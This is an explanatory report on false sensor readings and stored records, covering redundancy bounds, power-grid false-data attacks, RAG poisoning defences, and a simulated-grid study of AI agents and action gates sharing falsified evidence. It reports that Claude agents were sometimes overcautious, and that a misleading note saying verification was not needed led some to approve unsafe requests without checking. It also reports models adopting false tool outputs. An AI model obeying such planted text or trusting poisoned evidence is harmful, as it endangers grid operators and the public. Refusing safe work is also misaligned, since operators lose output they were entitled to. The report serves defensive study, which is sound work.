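Suppose for now that true readings are exact and depend on the state in a linear way, as in the DC model of a power grid. Pick any change in the state and count the readings that it would alter. Call the smallest such count, over all possible changes, d. Two guarantees follow:

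- If at least one reading is false, but no more than d − 1, the readings will contradict one another.
- If no more than (d − 1)/2 readings are false, rounded down, a program can find and correct them.

False readings go undetected only if they match the effect of a real change in the state, which is the condition a = Hc. Every real change alters at least d readings, so an attacker who alters fewer than d leaves readings that contradict each other.

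Correction takes more readings because the program has to choose between competing explanations. Suppose a change would alter exactly four readings, and two of them show it while the other two don't. Either the change happened and the two readings that don't show it are false, or it didn't happen and the two that do are false. Both explanations require two false readings, so the program can't tell which is right. It can therefore correct q false readings only if every change alters more than 2q readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proves this and points out that the same condition applies to error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message.

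A change can alter at most all of the readings, so correction can never be guaranteed once half of them are false. At that point, the false readings can support their version of events as well as the true ones support theirs.

The three meters that measure the same quantity have d = 3. Two false readings among them always cause a contradiction, but a program can correct the error only if just one reading is false. In the earlier example, two false readings agreed with each other, so the program deleted the true one.

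### The tank again

The tank has two unknowns, the inflow and the outflow, and the change in level equals the difference between them. If only one flow changes, its meters and the level gauges change. If both flows rise by the same amount, both sets of flow meters change but the level stays the same. Any change in the flows therefore affects at least two of the three kinds of sensor, so d is the sum of the two smallest sensor counts in each row below.

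| Inflow meters | Outflow meters | Level gauges | d | False readings always detected | False readings always located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Where an engineer puts sensors can matter more than how many there are. The last two rows both have six sensors. When spread evenly, they detect any three false readings. With four of them on the inflow pipe, they are no better than the original three, because someone could still alter the outflow and level records together without causing a contradiction.

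The table gives guarantees for the worst case, and a particular falsehood may be easier to find. A second level gauge leaves d at 2, yet it would solve the original puzzle if only the first gauge's record were false. The second gauge would show the tank gaining 120 m³, which would match the flow meters. But if the inflow record were false, both gauges would show a gain of 20 m³, and the agent could not tell which flow meter to doubt. A second inflow meter would show which one was wrong.

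Correction can be worse than no correction when more readings are false than the method can handle. Suppose the tank has two inflow meters, one outflow meter and two gauges, and both gauges wrongly show a gain of 20 m³. Each inflow meter correctly reads 720 m³, and the outflow meter correctly reads 600 m³. A program that assumes at most one false reading will find only one explanation that fits, an outflow of 700 m³. It will reject the accurate outflow reading and confirm the false level.

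The operator also needs to know how full the tank is, which the table does not cover. The flow meters can't expose a constant error in a level gauge, so only other measurements of the level can reveal it. Two level measurements are enough to show a disagreement, but locating a single fault takes three. To be sure of locating any one false sensor, including one with a constant error, the operator needs at least six sensors: three for the level, two on one pipe and one on the other.

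Ordinary measurement error weakens all these guarantees. The count tells us how many false readings the sensors can tolerate, but not how far off a false reading must be before anyone notices it.

### Readings over time

A sensor that does not respond to a change at once may respond later. If one tank drains into another, extra water in the upper tank leaves the lower gauge unchanged at first, but it raises the lower level within the hour. Fawzi and colleagues extend the count to cover this. In their model, the state moves from one time step to the next as x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t), where e(t) holds the false amounts. A program can correct q false sensors after T steps exactly when, for every nonzero state z,

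|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q

Here Aᵀ⁻¹ means A raised to the power T − 1, and "supp" means the set of sensors with a nonzero reading. The formula counts each sensor once if it responds at any of the T steps, because repeated readings from one sensor are still evidence from only that sensor.

Extending the history beyond n steps doesn't help, where n is the number of unknowns in the state, because any sensor that is going to respond will have done so by then. The model leaves out random errors, which more data can still average out in practice.

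Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost every choice of A and C allows the largest possible number of corrections, which is the highest whole number below half the number of sensors. "Almost every" means that matrices with randomly drawn entries are practically never exceptions. But the matrices for real plants contain many exact zeros, which a random draw would not produce. For example, an outflow meter does not respond to the inflow at all. Because of such zeros, the tank with five sensors is guaranteed to allow correction of only one false reading, although the maximum for five sensors is two.

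The proof also assumes that the same sensors are false throughout. Tabuada (2019) defends this assumption in his lecture slides, *Secure CPS*, arguing that compromising another sensor takes time, so the set stays fixed in the meantime. He adds that the results hold whether someone alters the sensor or the link from it, and that the approach now extends, at least in concept, to nonlinear systems. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) still relies on a fixed set of limited size. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the theory to false commands, but it also needs a limit on how many sensors and actuators are affected.

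Tabuada's reason is much weaker for stored records. Someone with permission to edit a historian can change one tag's values for the morning and another's for the afternoon without breaking into a second device. Over a long enough window, every tag could be false at some point, and the count would guarantee nothing.

Even when the guarantee holds, finding the false sensors can take too much computation. The ideal method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, but Fawzi and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They propose minimising the total size of the discrepancies instead, which is fast but may correct for fewer false sensors. For three meters that measure the same quantity, their method picks the middle reading. Given 13.0, 10.1 and 9.9, it returns 10.1, whereas least squares returns 11.0.

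### The security index

The value of d describes the weakest point in a whole plant, but an operator may care more about one particular reading. For this, power engineers use the security index, which is the smallest number of readings, including that one, that someone would have to alter together to falsify it without causing a contradiction. The lowest index in a plant equals d. With four inflow meters, one outflow meter and one gauge, each inflow reading has an index of 5, but the outflow and level readings still have an index of 2, so the three extra meters protect a reading the operator may not need.

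Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks in Power Networks*, give a small example in which the usual check for redundancy misses a weakness. Five readings have security indices of 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. The check identifies the fourth as critical and the other four as redundant, but it does not show that the first and last readings can both be false and still agree with each other.

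Computing the index is also NP-hard in general, but Hendrickx and colleagues found a fast exact method for grids with meters on every line and bus. The method computed all the indices for a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid in 29 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time. An operator could therefore repeat the calculation whenever the grid's layout or meters change.

Having many meters does not ensure a high index. Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, studied a 14-bus model grid with 54 readings for 13 unknowns, more than utilities normally have. For most of the readings, someone could falsify that one reading unnoticed by altering just six others, and the smallest undetectable set had four readings. So d is 4, and the estimator is guaranteed to correct only one false reading. In the 118-bus grid, which had 490 readings, altering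 six others was also enough for most of them.

Automatically deleting suspect readings can further reduce the number of false readings an attacker needs. According to *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (2015), an attacker who makes the estimator discard good readings needs at most half as many false ones as an attacker who avoids detection altogether. The counting rule has a similar gap between detection and correction. An agent takes on the same risk if it responds to a contradiction by discarding the odd reading, but not if it stops and asks for an inspection.

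### Which readings to protect

Utilities can also protect certain readings from alteration. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect every false data injection of the form a = Hc. A basic set contains just enough readings to determine the whole state, which is as many readings as there are unknowns.

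Nobody can fake a change in the state if the protected readings determine it, because faking the change would require altering at least one of those readings. Otherwise, some change in the state leaves every protected reading the same, and someone can fake that change by altering only unprotected readings.

For the two flows in the tank example, two protected readings are enough if they measure different things, such as the inflow and the change in level. If both protected readings came from inflow meters, someone could still alter the outflow and level records together. To protect the answer to the operator's question, one of the protected readings has to be the level itself.

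Most grids have too many unknowns to protect a full set straight away, so Dán and Sandberg looked at partial protection. In the 14-bus grid, protecting a single meter made little difference. They also tried protecting whole remote terminal units, the devices that gather a substation's readings and send them to the control centre. Protecting four units, at buses 2, 6, 7 and 9, was enough for complete protection. When the four protected units were instead at buses 2, 8, 10 and 13, someone with access to three other units could still alter eight readings unnoticed.

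In the 118-bus grid, the best plan that Dán and Sandberg found protected 34 units. Even when protection was almost complete, an attacker with access to only a few of the remaining units could falsify a reading unnoticed. A utility that protects only some of the units may gain little security against an attacker who knows which ones are unprotected.

A reading needs protection at every step from the sensor to the agent. Encrypting the link from a substation does not stop someone from miscalibrating the sensor or editing the data historian afterwards.

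### Copies and common causes

A single effort can often produce several false readings, though everything so far assumes that each one takes a separate effort. Suppose a gateway, a computer that passes data between two networks, feeds both the plant's historian and a second database in the cloud. If the gateway alters a value, both databases will store the same false number, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards meant to back each other up.

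The counting rule still works if it counts independent routes instead of readings. Dán and Sandberg do this when they count terminal units, since one compromised unit can falsify everything it sends. For the tank with two inflow meters, one outflow meter and two gauges, d is 3 if each sensor has its own route. If both gauges report through one controller, they count as one, and d falls to 2. If all five sensors report through one gateway, d is 1 and the checks guarantee nothing against someone who controls the gateway.

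An agent that takes all its readings from a single historian is in the same position. If a person can edit every tag in that historian, d is 1 no matter how many sensors the tank has. To check the historian, the agent needs an independent reading, such as one that a technician takes from a local display beside the tank.

A plant's tag list does not show these dependencies. Two level tags may come from two gauges, or from one gauge whose signal the historian stores under two names. Two gauges may share a power supply, a calibration procedure or a technician who misread the manual for both. An engineer has to trace each reading to its source before counting it as independent evidence.

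### Programs that failed together

People often assume that separate teams will make different mistakes. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the outputs. If the versions failed independently, two would rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

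Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a version they had already tested extensively.

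Every program was right more than 99 percent of the time, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The shared faults appeared at more than one university, and Knight and Leveson found no flaw in the specification that explained them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way.

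The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and most were written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not carry over to other software. They argue that calculations that assume the programs fail independently will overstate how reliable voting is, but they do not conclude that voting is useless.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models have made code easy to produce. Asking several agents to read the same tank history and vote is similar but has a worse flaw, because the agents share the evidence as well as any common habits of reasoning. If the level record is false, five agents can reach the same wrong answer without any of them making a mistake.

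Two versions can still be useful if the system can respond safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's flap control system, which compared the outputs of two different programs and disconnected if they differed too much, leaving the crew with backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its programs disagreed. Neither system had to work out which program was wrong. A plant can use d = 2 in the same way if refusing to act is safe.

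### Detectors that draw on several sources

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well redundancy works when a program learns the relations between sources from data. The study used recordings from 17 channels on a hydraulic test rig. One program predicted the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator, while a detector checked the channels for inconsistencies.

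The detector did well on the usual measures, flagging 82.8 percent of random errors in single channels and raising false alarms on about 3 percent of normal data. Chebolu and colleagues then considered someone who controls one to four channels and wants to change a particular prediction. For 64.7 percent of the combinations of channels and prediction, some small coordinated change would shift the prediction without changing the detector's output, to a first approximation.

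This happens because the detector condensed 85 features of the data into eight numbers, so it cannot detect changes that cancel out in those numbers. A version that kept all 85 features had no such complete blind spots. Two neural-network detectors had none either, but targeted changes still produced falsely reassuring results without an alarm for 24 to 39 combinations in each training run. A falsely reassuring result might be a report that a failing cooler is healthy.

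The danger also depended on which component the prediction was for. With the same detector and the same two channels, a targeted change moved the accumulator prediction more than a hundred times as far as the cooler prediction. A set of sensors that protects one decision may leave another exposed, so an operator can't certify a set as redundant for all decisions at once.

A second test used five sources of data on Indian farming (rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser and acreage) to predict crop yields. Of the 31 possible combinations of sources, six allowed a harmful change that the linear detector could not pick up. Adding a direct check on fertiliser cut the number to two, and adding one on acreage cut it to none. As with the power grids, a few well-chosen checks were enough to eliminate these undetectable changes. All these tests altered recorded data offline, and the calculation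 applies most reliably to small changes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often an attack on a working plant would succeed.

Chebolu and colleagues also used their calculation to decide what to inspect first. Ten checks in that order found a median of four confirmed weaknesses, compared with none in random order. Simply ranking the sources by their influence on the prediction also found four. A plant that can't trace every reading could start with those that would most change the agent's answer.

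### Voting among retrieved passages

RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A false passage can therefore affect only one of the answers being combined. If few enough passages are false, the method can certify that the combined answer will remain accurate whatever those passages contain.

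In a simple vote among passages, each false passage that replaces a true one moves one vote from the right answer to a wrong one, which cuts the lead by two. To withstand q false passages, the right answer therefore needs a lead of more than 2q votes, the same threshold as for sensors. If four of five passages support the right answer and the fifth is irrelevant, the vote can withstand one false passage but not two. With only two relevant passages, one false passage could produce a tie, and some questions in Zhang and colleagues' tests had fewer than two.

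Answering from passages separately also fails when no passage contains the whole answer. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The attack succeeded on 1 percent of questions, but the system answered only 5 percent correctly. They caution that this was an extreme setting of the method. Still, diagnosing a plant fault usually means combining an alarm, a valve position and a maintenance note, none of which gives the answer alone.

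One defence filters the retrieved passages before the model reads them together. It groups the passages using a second embedding model and keeps the largest cluster, then removes passages that open by repeating the question. When these steps disagree, a language model can also check passages against what it learned in training. On three sets of questions, this defence cut the attack's success rate from 64–87 percent to 3–14 percent. On HotpotQA, the system answered 58 percent of questions correctly under attack.

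Those results came from tests with five false passages among 50 retrieved, so most of the passages were true. The filter carries no guarantee, and when attackers reworded the passages to evade it, they succeeded on 32 percent of questions in one set, or 15 percent if the language model always ran its check. That check would help little with a plant's private records, because the model's general knowledge doesn't cover them.

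*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) tests how much each passage influences the answer. The model answers once with all five passages, then again with each passage left out in turn. The program discards the passage whose removal changes the answer most or makes the model less uncertain, and the model answers again without it. No false passage succeeded in the completed tests, but Kumar and colleagues wrote the false passages themselves and have not yet tried the defence against stronger attacks such as PoisonedRAG.

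Leaving out one passage at a time is likely to work poorly if two false passages agree, because removing either leaves the other to support the same answer. It could also discard a true record that is the only one on its subject. If only one incident report describes a rare pump fault, removing it may change the answer more than removing any other passage.

Such methods also tend to assume a narrow kind of attacker. Xu and colleagues classify RobustRAG among the defences that protect a known, fixed set of questions. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 31 describe attacks that target a wide range of future questions or records, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

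For plant records, the weakest assumption is that each passage is an independent source. One technician's mistaken note may appear in the shift log, the monthly report and an agent's own memory of an earlier task. A vote would count three passages in favour of the mistake, and a certificate that allows for one false passage would not apply, even though only one person was wrong.

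## What happened when an agent and its safety check shared false evidence?

An action gate is a fixed program outside an agent that approves or refuses each action the agent proposes. A gate can catch an agent's mistakes, but if both rely on the same false readings, the gate may approve a dangerous action that those readings led the agent to propose. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) called this a shared-evidence failure and measured it on a simulated power grid. When the shared readings were false, an ordinary gate approved 95 percent of unsafe requests. A gate that also consulted independent meters approved 3.1 percent, but it rejected 22 percent of safe requests when all the data were sound.

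### A feeder close to its voltage limit

The simulation used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network. Solar panels raise the voltage around them when they send more power into the network. The voltage had to stay at or below 1.05 times its nominal value. Each test case was a request to let certain solar units increase their output.

The gates and agents had no access to the simulator's true voltages. They had only measurements and network records, which Xia could falsify. A separate evaluator used the true state to determine whether an approved increase would break the limit. All 1,654 requests were borderline, and every safe one would have left the voltage within 1 percent of the limit. The error rates are therefore much higher than they would be for everyday requests.

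In the ordinary gate, a state estimator calculated the present voltages, two bad-data tests checked the residuals, and a computer model of the feeder then predicted the voltages after the increase. The gate approved a request if the data passed both tests and every predicted voltage was within the limit. With sound data, it approved 3 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 3 percent of safe ones.

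The weakness was the solar units' reports, which reached the utility through cloud services. Many of these reports were almost critical measurements because the feeder had few other readings to check them against. The inverter flaws that Forescout disclosed are one reason to take false solar data seriously.

Xia assumed a strong attacker who knew the feeder's model and controlled all the solar telemetry. The false data typically changed no reported voltage by more than about half a percent, and it usually passed the bad-data tests. The gate approved 95 percent of the 147 unsafe requests in this part of the study, although it would have rejected 99 percent of them with true data. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the company making the request, the gate approved 39 percent.

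A stricter limit gave poor protection. With a safety margin of 0.5 percent, the gate still approved 71 percent of unsafe requests under attack and rejected half of the safe ones in normal operation. With a margin of 1 percent, it approved 22 percent of unsafe requests but rejected every safe one. Errors in a gate's model can be as harmful as false readings. Rafy found in *TwinGridShield* (2026) that a gate accepted 30 percent of unsafe actions when power lines could carry 20 percent less than its model assumed.

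### Asking the same source again

Xia's gate checked four of the solar units' voltages by reading them a second time, but it still approved 94 percent of unsafe requests because the attacker sent the same false values again.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, found the same pattern when a language model analysed tables through a tool that returned false results. In one experiment, they let the model either start again or review its first answer. When the second look returned true data, the model got 48 of 48 answers right by starting again and 47 of 48 by reviewing. When the second look also returned false data, it got none right either way.

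Adding a second model to check the first helps less than adding a second source of evidence. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, using simulated computer operations such as restarting jobs and changing access rights. Two checks had to agree before an action went ahead. The table shows how often the checks approved an unsafe action.

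| | Both checks used the agent's source | One check used an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The advantage depended on the second source being correct and on the model understanding it. When every source was out of date, two different models with separate sources still approved 41 percent of unsafe actions. In another test, on financial tables, an independent source did not help. One of the two checking models rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers when it had the correct table. Both models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, so stronger ones might have used the evidence better.

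*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that a program that receives only agents' reports cannot, in general, distinguish independent confirmation from repetition. Identical reports from two agents may be based on two different meters or on one shared database.

When reports share errors, there is a simple way to estimate how much they are worth. In a model where all n reports are equally reliable and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

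n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models that were acting as judges. The formula gives 3.5, which matches their own estimate of what the ten judges were worth. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. If all the judges relied on the same false voltage, ρ would be close to 1, and ten of them would be worth little more than one.

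Language models do not seem to make this correction by themselves. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) covers models that classified suspicious network traffic using several tools, some of which gave false results. When the models adopted a false result, 95 percent of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed.

### How the gate used independent meters

Xia's improved gate read four smart meters at customers' homes and businesses. These meters also measure voltage, and the attacker did not control them. The benefit depended heavily on how the gate used the readings.

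To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose the true voltage at a meter is 1.040, false solar data have lowered the estimate to 1.034, and the request would add 0.012. The real voltage would reach 1.052, which is over the limit, but the ordinary gate predicts 1.046. The meter has a standard error of about 0.003 and happens to read exactly 1.040.

| Use of the meter reading | Calculation | Decision |
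|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the estimate | They differ by 0.006, or two standard errors | No alarm, so approve |
| Add it to the estimator's data | The estimate rises to about 1.035, and 1.035 + 0.012 = 1.047 | Approve |
| Check the limit directly | 1.040 + 0.012 = 1.052 | Reject |

The comparison fails because an error of this size is not unusual for the meter. The direct check replaces the estimated voltage with the measured one and tests whether the voltage will stay within the limit, rather than whether the estimate is wrong.

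The gate could also run a probe, carrying out a quarter or half of the requested increase and measuring whether the voltage responds as the model predicts. The next table compares these methods. False telemetry and wrong phase labels (explained below) are separate tests, and the last column shows normal operation with sound data.

| Gate | Unsafe approved, false telemetry | Unsafe approved, wrong phase labels | Safe rejected, sound data |
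|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Asks the solar units again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Compares meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Checks the limit directly with meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Runs a probe only | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Direct check and probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The probe added almost no protection against false telemetry because the model predicted the change in voltage correctly but started from the wrong level. The gate that used both methods had a result of 3.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 1.3 to 7.3 percent). None of the unsafe requests that gate approved would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 percent.

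Most of the safe requests that the direct check rejected were close to the limit. It rejected 56 percent of safe requests within 0.25 percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those between 0.75 and 1 percent away. A utility could therefore use the extra check only for requests near the limit and lose little solar output on other requests.

The rate of unsafe approvals also depended on how the gate chose meters. It picked places where the model predicted the largest rise in voltage. When it instead picked those with the highest estimated voltage, unsafe approvals under the direct check rose from 3.2 to 15 percent, because the false data had influenced those estimates.

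### Why the estimator wasted the same readings

Xia compared the direct check with a seemingly natural alternative, adding the good readings to a state estimator. To make the comparison fair, Xia set both gates to reject about 10 percent of safe requests in half of the cases, then tested them on the other half. The direct check approved 8.4 percent of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 31.9 percent. The direct check's rate was higher than the 3.1 percent reported earlier because these settings were looser.

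The estimator treated the false solar readings as similarly accurate to its four new readings, so the new readings typically corrected only 16 percent of the estimate's error. With sixteen meters, the estimator still approved 15 percent of unsafe requests, about the same share as the direct check approved with one meter.

Xia could close most of the gap by setting the estimator to give the solar readings far less weight. Unsafe approvals then fell to 10.4 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the direct check. But this requires knowing in advance which channel to distrust. A program that learned the weights from how often sources agree could do worse. In the network-traffic study, when the same corruption persistently affected two tools, a standard method of this kind rated the side giving false evidence as almost certainly reliable.

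The estimator was a better choice than the direct check when only a few readings were false. When the attacker controlled only the requesting company's telemetry, the version of the estimator that gave solar readings less weight approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check. It could use true readings from other companies' solar units, while the direct check used only four meters.

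### One, four or sixteen meters

More meters made the gate that combined the direct check with a probe safer, but also made it reject more safe requests.

| Meters read | Unsafe approved under false telemetry | Safe rejected with sound data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 3% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 37% |

The gate rejected a request if any meter's reading plus the predicted rise exceeded the limit. Adding meters made the gate more likely to catch a real problem, but also more likely to reject a request because of ordinary measurement error. Xia suggests allowing a small tolerance when a gate uses many meters.

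Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5 to 0.1 percent lowered the direct check's unsafe approvals from 4.0 to 1.4 percent and its rejections of safe requests from 36 to 9 percent. A utility may therefore strengthen the check more by calibrating four meters well than by reading sixteen inaccurate ones.

The attacks in these results were designed to deceive the ordinary gate. Attacks adapted to the improved gate raised its unsafe approvals to 20 percent. Xia concludes that a designer has to trace the source of everything the gate uses, including the inputs to the gate's own model. Xia now calculates the predicted rise from the utility's commands instead of the solar units' reports.

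### When the labels were wrong

A feeder usually carries power on three separate wires, called phases, and the utility's records list which phase each solar unit and meter is connected to. If the records list the wrong phase for a solar unit, the gate's model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire. Utilities can make this mistake themselves, without an attacker.

The ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests when phase labels were wrong. The direct check reduced this only to 28 percent, because the smart meters' labels came from the same records as the model. A meter could report its voltage accurately while the gate assigned the reading to the wrong wire. The meters were independent of the solar telemetry, but they did not provide an independent check on the phase labels.

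A probe was more useful here because it tested the model's prediction against a real change. Together, the direct check and the probe cut unsafe approvals to 12 percent. Many of the remaining failures followed a quarter-size probe, whose effect on the voltage was often too small to distinguish from measurement error. A larger probe would give clearer evidence, but it could push the voltage over the limit.

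Other false records were easier to catch. When the records gave the wrong position for a switch, the ordinary gate's bad-data tests stopped every request, safe or unsafe, so the gate would have blocked all these requests until someone corrected the record.

### What the Claude agents did

Xia then replaced the simple proposer with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each agent could estimate the feeder's state, predict the effect of an action, list and read smart meters, run one probe, and approve, reduce, reject or escalate the request. Labels on the tools showed where their data came from. The study ran 1,500 episodes on 150 cases and cost $61 in total.

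The agents did not fail as the ordinary gate had, although Xia expected them to because they had the same false estimate and the same model. Without being told to verify the data, Haiku read smart meters in 89 percent of episodes, Opus in 97 percent and Sonnet in all of them. When the telemetry was false, the agents noticed meter readings above the estimate and cut back, rejected or escalated the requests. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests led to a violation, whereas a script that trusted the estimate carried out every one. With 174 requests, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2 percent.

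The agents were also more cautious than necessary. In the 23 safe cases with sound data, they released 68 to 76 percent of the requested solar output. The trusting script released 96 percent when the meter-based gate checked its proposals.

The agents were less cautious after Xia added a misleading message from the company making the request, which said verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all next to the solar units and none where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none in full.

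Wrong phase labels caused violations in four of 23 unsafe requests for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. When Xia wrote the checking rules into the prompt, the counts changed to one, four and two, differences small enough to be due to chance. A script that followed the written rules exactly still allowed six violations, so perfect compliance would not have prevented every violation. The gate used statistical tests that were more precise than rules short enough to fit in a prompt.

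Xia next applied the meter-based gate to the decisions that the agents had made without instructions. The gate removed seven of the eight violations, including all three that followed the misleading note, and caused no new ones. The remaining violation came from a wrong phase label.

Other agents have been much less careful with false data. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, falsified what tools returned to 14 models. When web searches returned plausible false results, the models gave the false answer 68 percent of the time, and 56 percent of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false search results.

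The difference may come from the evidence available to the agents. Xia's agents had a separate, clearly labeled source, while the agents in the search test mostly had more searches of the same kind. Newer models may also be more careful. But a better source is not always enough. Zheng and colleagues showed independent evidence to two smaller models that had proposed unsafe actions, and 70 percent of the proposals were still unsafe after the models reconsidered them.

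### A voluntary or a required check

In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the meter-based gate as a tool. In the voluntary version, the agent could choose whether to call it. In the required version, the grid would carry out an approval only if the checker had issued a token for exactly that action. Each model ran 298 episodes per version, and the false-telemetry cases included the misleading note.

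When the checker was optional, Haiku called it in 93 percent of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring it did not reduce violations. Out of 164 episodes with an unsafe request, Haiku had 10 violations when the checker was optional and 12 when it was required, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. These differences could easily be due to chance.

In almost all of these violations, the checker had wrongly verified the approval, mostly because of phase labels. After a quarter-size probe, 44 of the 135 actions it verified were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half-size probe. For agents that already check their work, improving the checker would therefore help more than forcing them to use it.

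A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though under the compulsory rule it also released no solar power because it never obtained a token. Plant operators cannot be sure that their agent will call the checker, especially after a software update or a misleading message. The requirement reduced the safe output released by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, which may be an acceptable loss in return for a guarantee that the check will run.

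A fixed program should also interpret the check's result. In the network-traffic study, language models sometimes cited a score in support of the wrong answer when it pointed to the right one. A simple rule that used the same score never adopted the false answer.

### From live readings to stored history

Xia falsified live telemetry and configuration records, not an archive of past measurements. An agent and its gate would share false evidence in the same way if both queried an altered historian, but the problem would be harder to fix. A gate can test a claim about the present voltage by reading a smart meter, but to test a claim about last Tuesday's voltage it would need a record that someone stored separately at the time.

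Similarly, a probe can show how the feeder responds today, which helps to expose a wrong label that is still in use, but it cannot confirm that a repair took place last year or that a pump ran for six hours yesterday.

The phase-label test may come closest to false operational history, because a stored record affected both the model and the meters. Even the best gate approved 12 percent of unsafe requests in that test, four times its rate under false telemetry. That figure comes from accidental errors in 98 unsafe requests, and deliberate changes to the records might be harder to detect.

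The exact rates may not apply to other networks. Xia tested one simulated feeder, and all the close calls occurred in one part of it that held half of the solar capacity. The simulation treated each request as a separate snapshot, with no delay in the meter data, although reading a smart meter on demand can take minutes. The agents came from one model family and used tools Xia designed, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

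For the tank in the earlier sections, a gate could calculate overflow from a technician's reading of a gauge on the tank instead of the level stored in the historian. It could then block the extra inflow without first identifying which stored record is false.

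## How can tampering with stored records be prevented or found?

A plant can protect its records at every step between the sensor and the agent. Most methods use cryptography to reveal changes made after a certain point, so they don't help if a value was already false by then. Catching those values requires evidence from outside the archive.

### Signing readings at the device

A device signs a reading by using a secret key to compute a short code from the value, the time and its own identity. If someone without the key changes the value, the code no longer matches.

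A reading should be signed as close to the sensor as possible, because any software that handles it first could alter it. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes a processor design in which dedicated hardware collects each measurement and encrypts it with an authentication code. A program receives the value only after the processor confirms that it is authentic and new, so replaying an old reading doesn't work. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) identifies sensors in control systems partly by tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, which are hard to copy.

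It also matters who holds the key. In *AMORT-V1* (2026), a scheme for authenticated reports from industrial equipment, a report can carry two codes. The controller shares the key for the first code and can check it immediately, but anyone with that key can also forge the code. The device makes the second code with a key that it keeps secret until later, so outsiders can eventually confirm where the report came from. Each device also numbers its reports consecutively, so a gap reveals a missing report.

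Even small devices can sign their records. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) reports that one signature of a type designed to withstand quantum computers takes 23 to 72 milliseconds on a low-power processor. Sending the signatures is the larger burden, since each signed record takes up 2,536 bytes. Signing 100 records as a batch cuts this to 140 bytes per record, but nobody can verify the first record until the batch is complete.

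A signature shows which device a value came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the value is true. If a badly calibrated gauge reads 3.1 m when the tank holds 5.1 m of water, the device will sign 3.1 m, and every later signature check will pass. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), on attacks against laser sensors, adds that signatures on a sensor's software typically leave out its calibration tables and settings. Someone could therefore change what the sensor reports without invalidating any signature. Langner suspected that Stuxnet used false calibration in this way.

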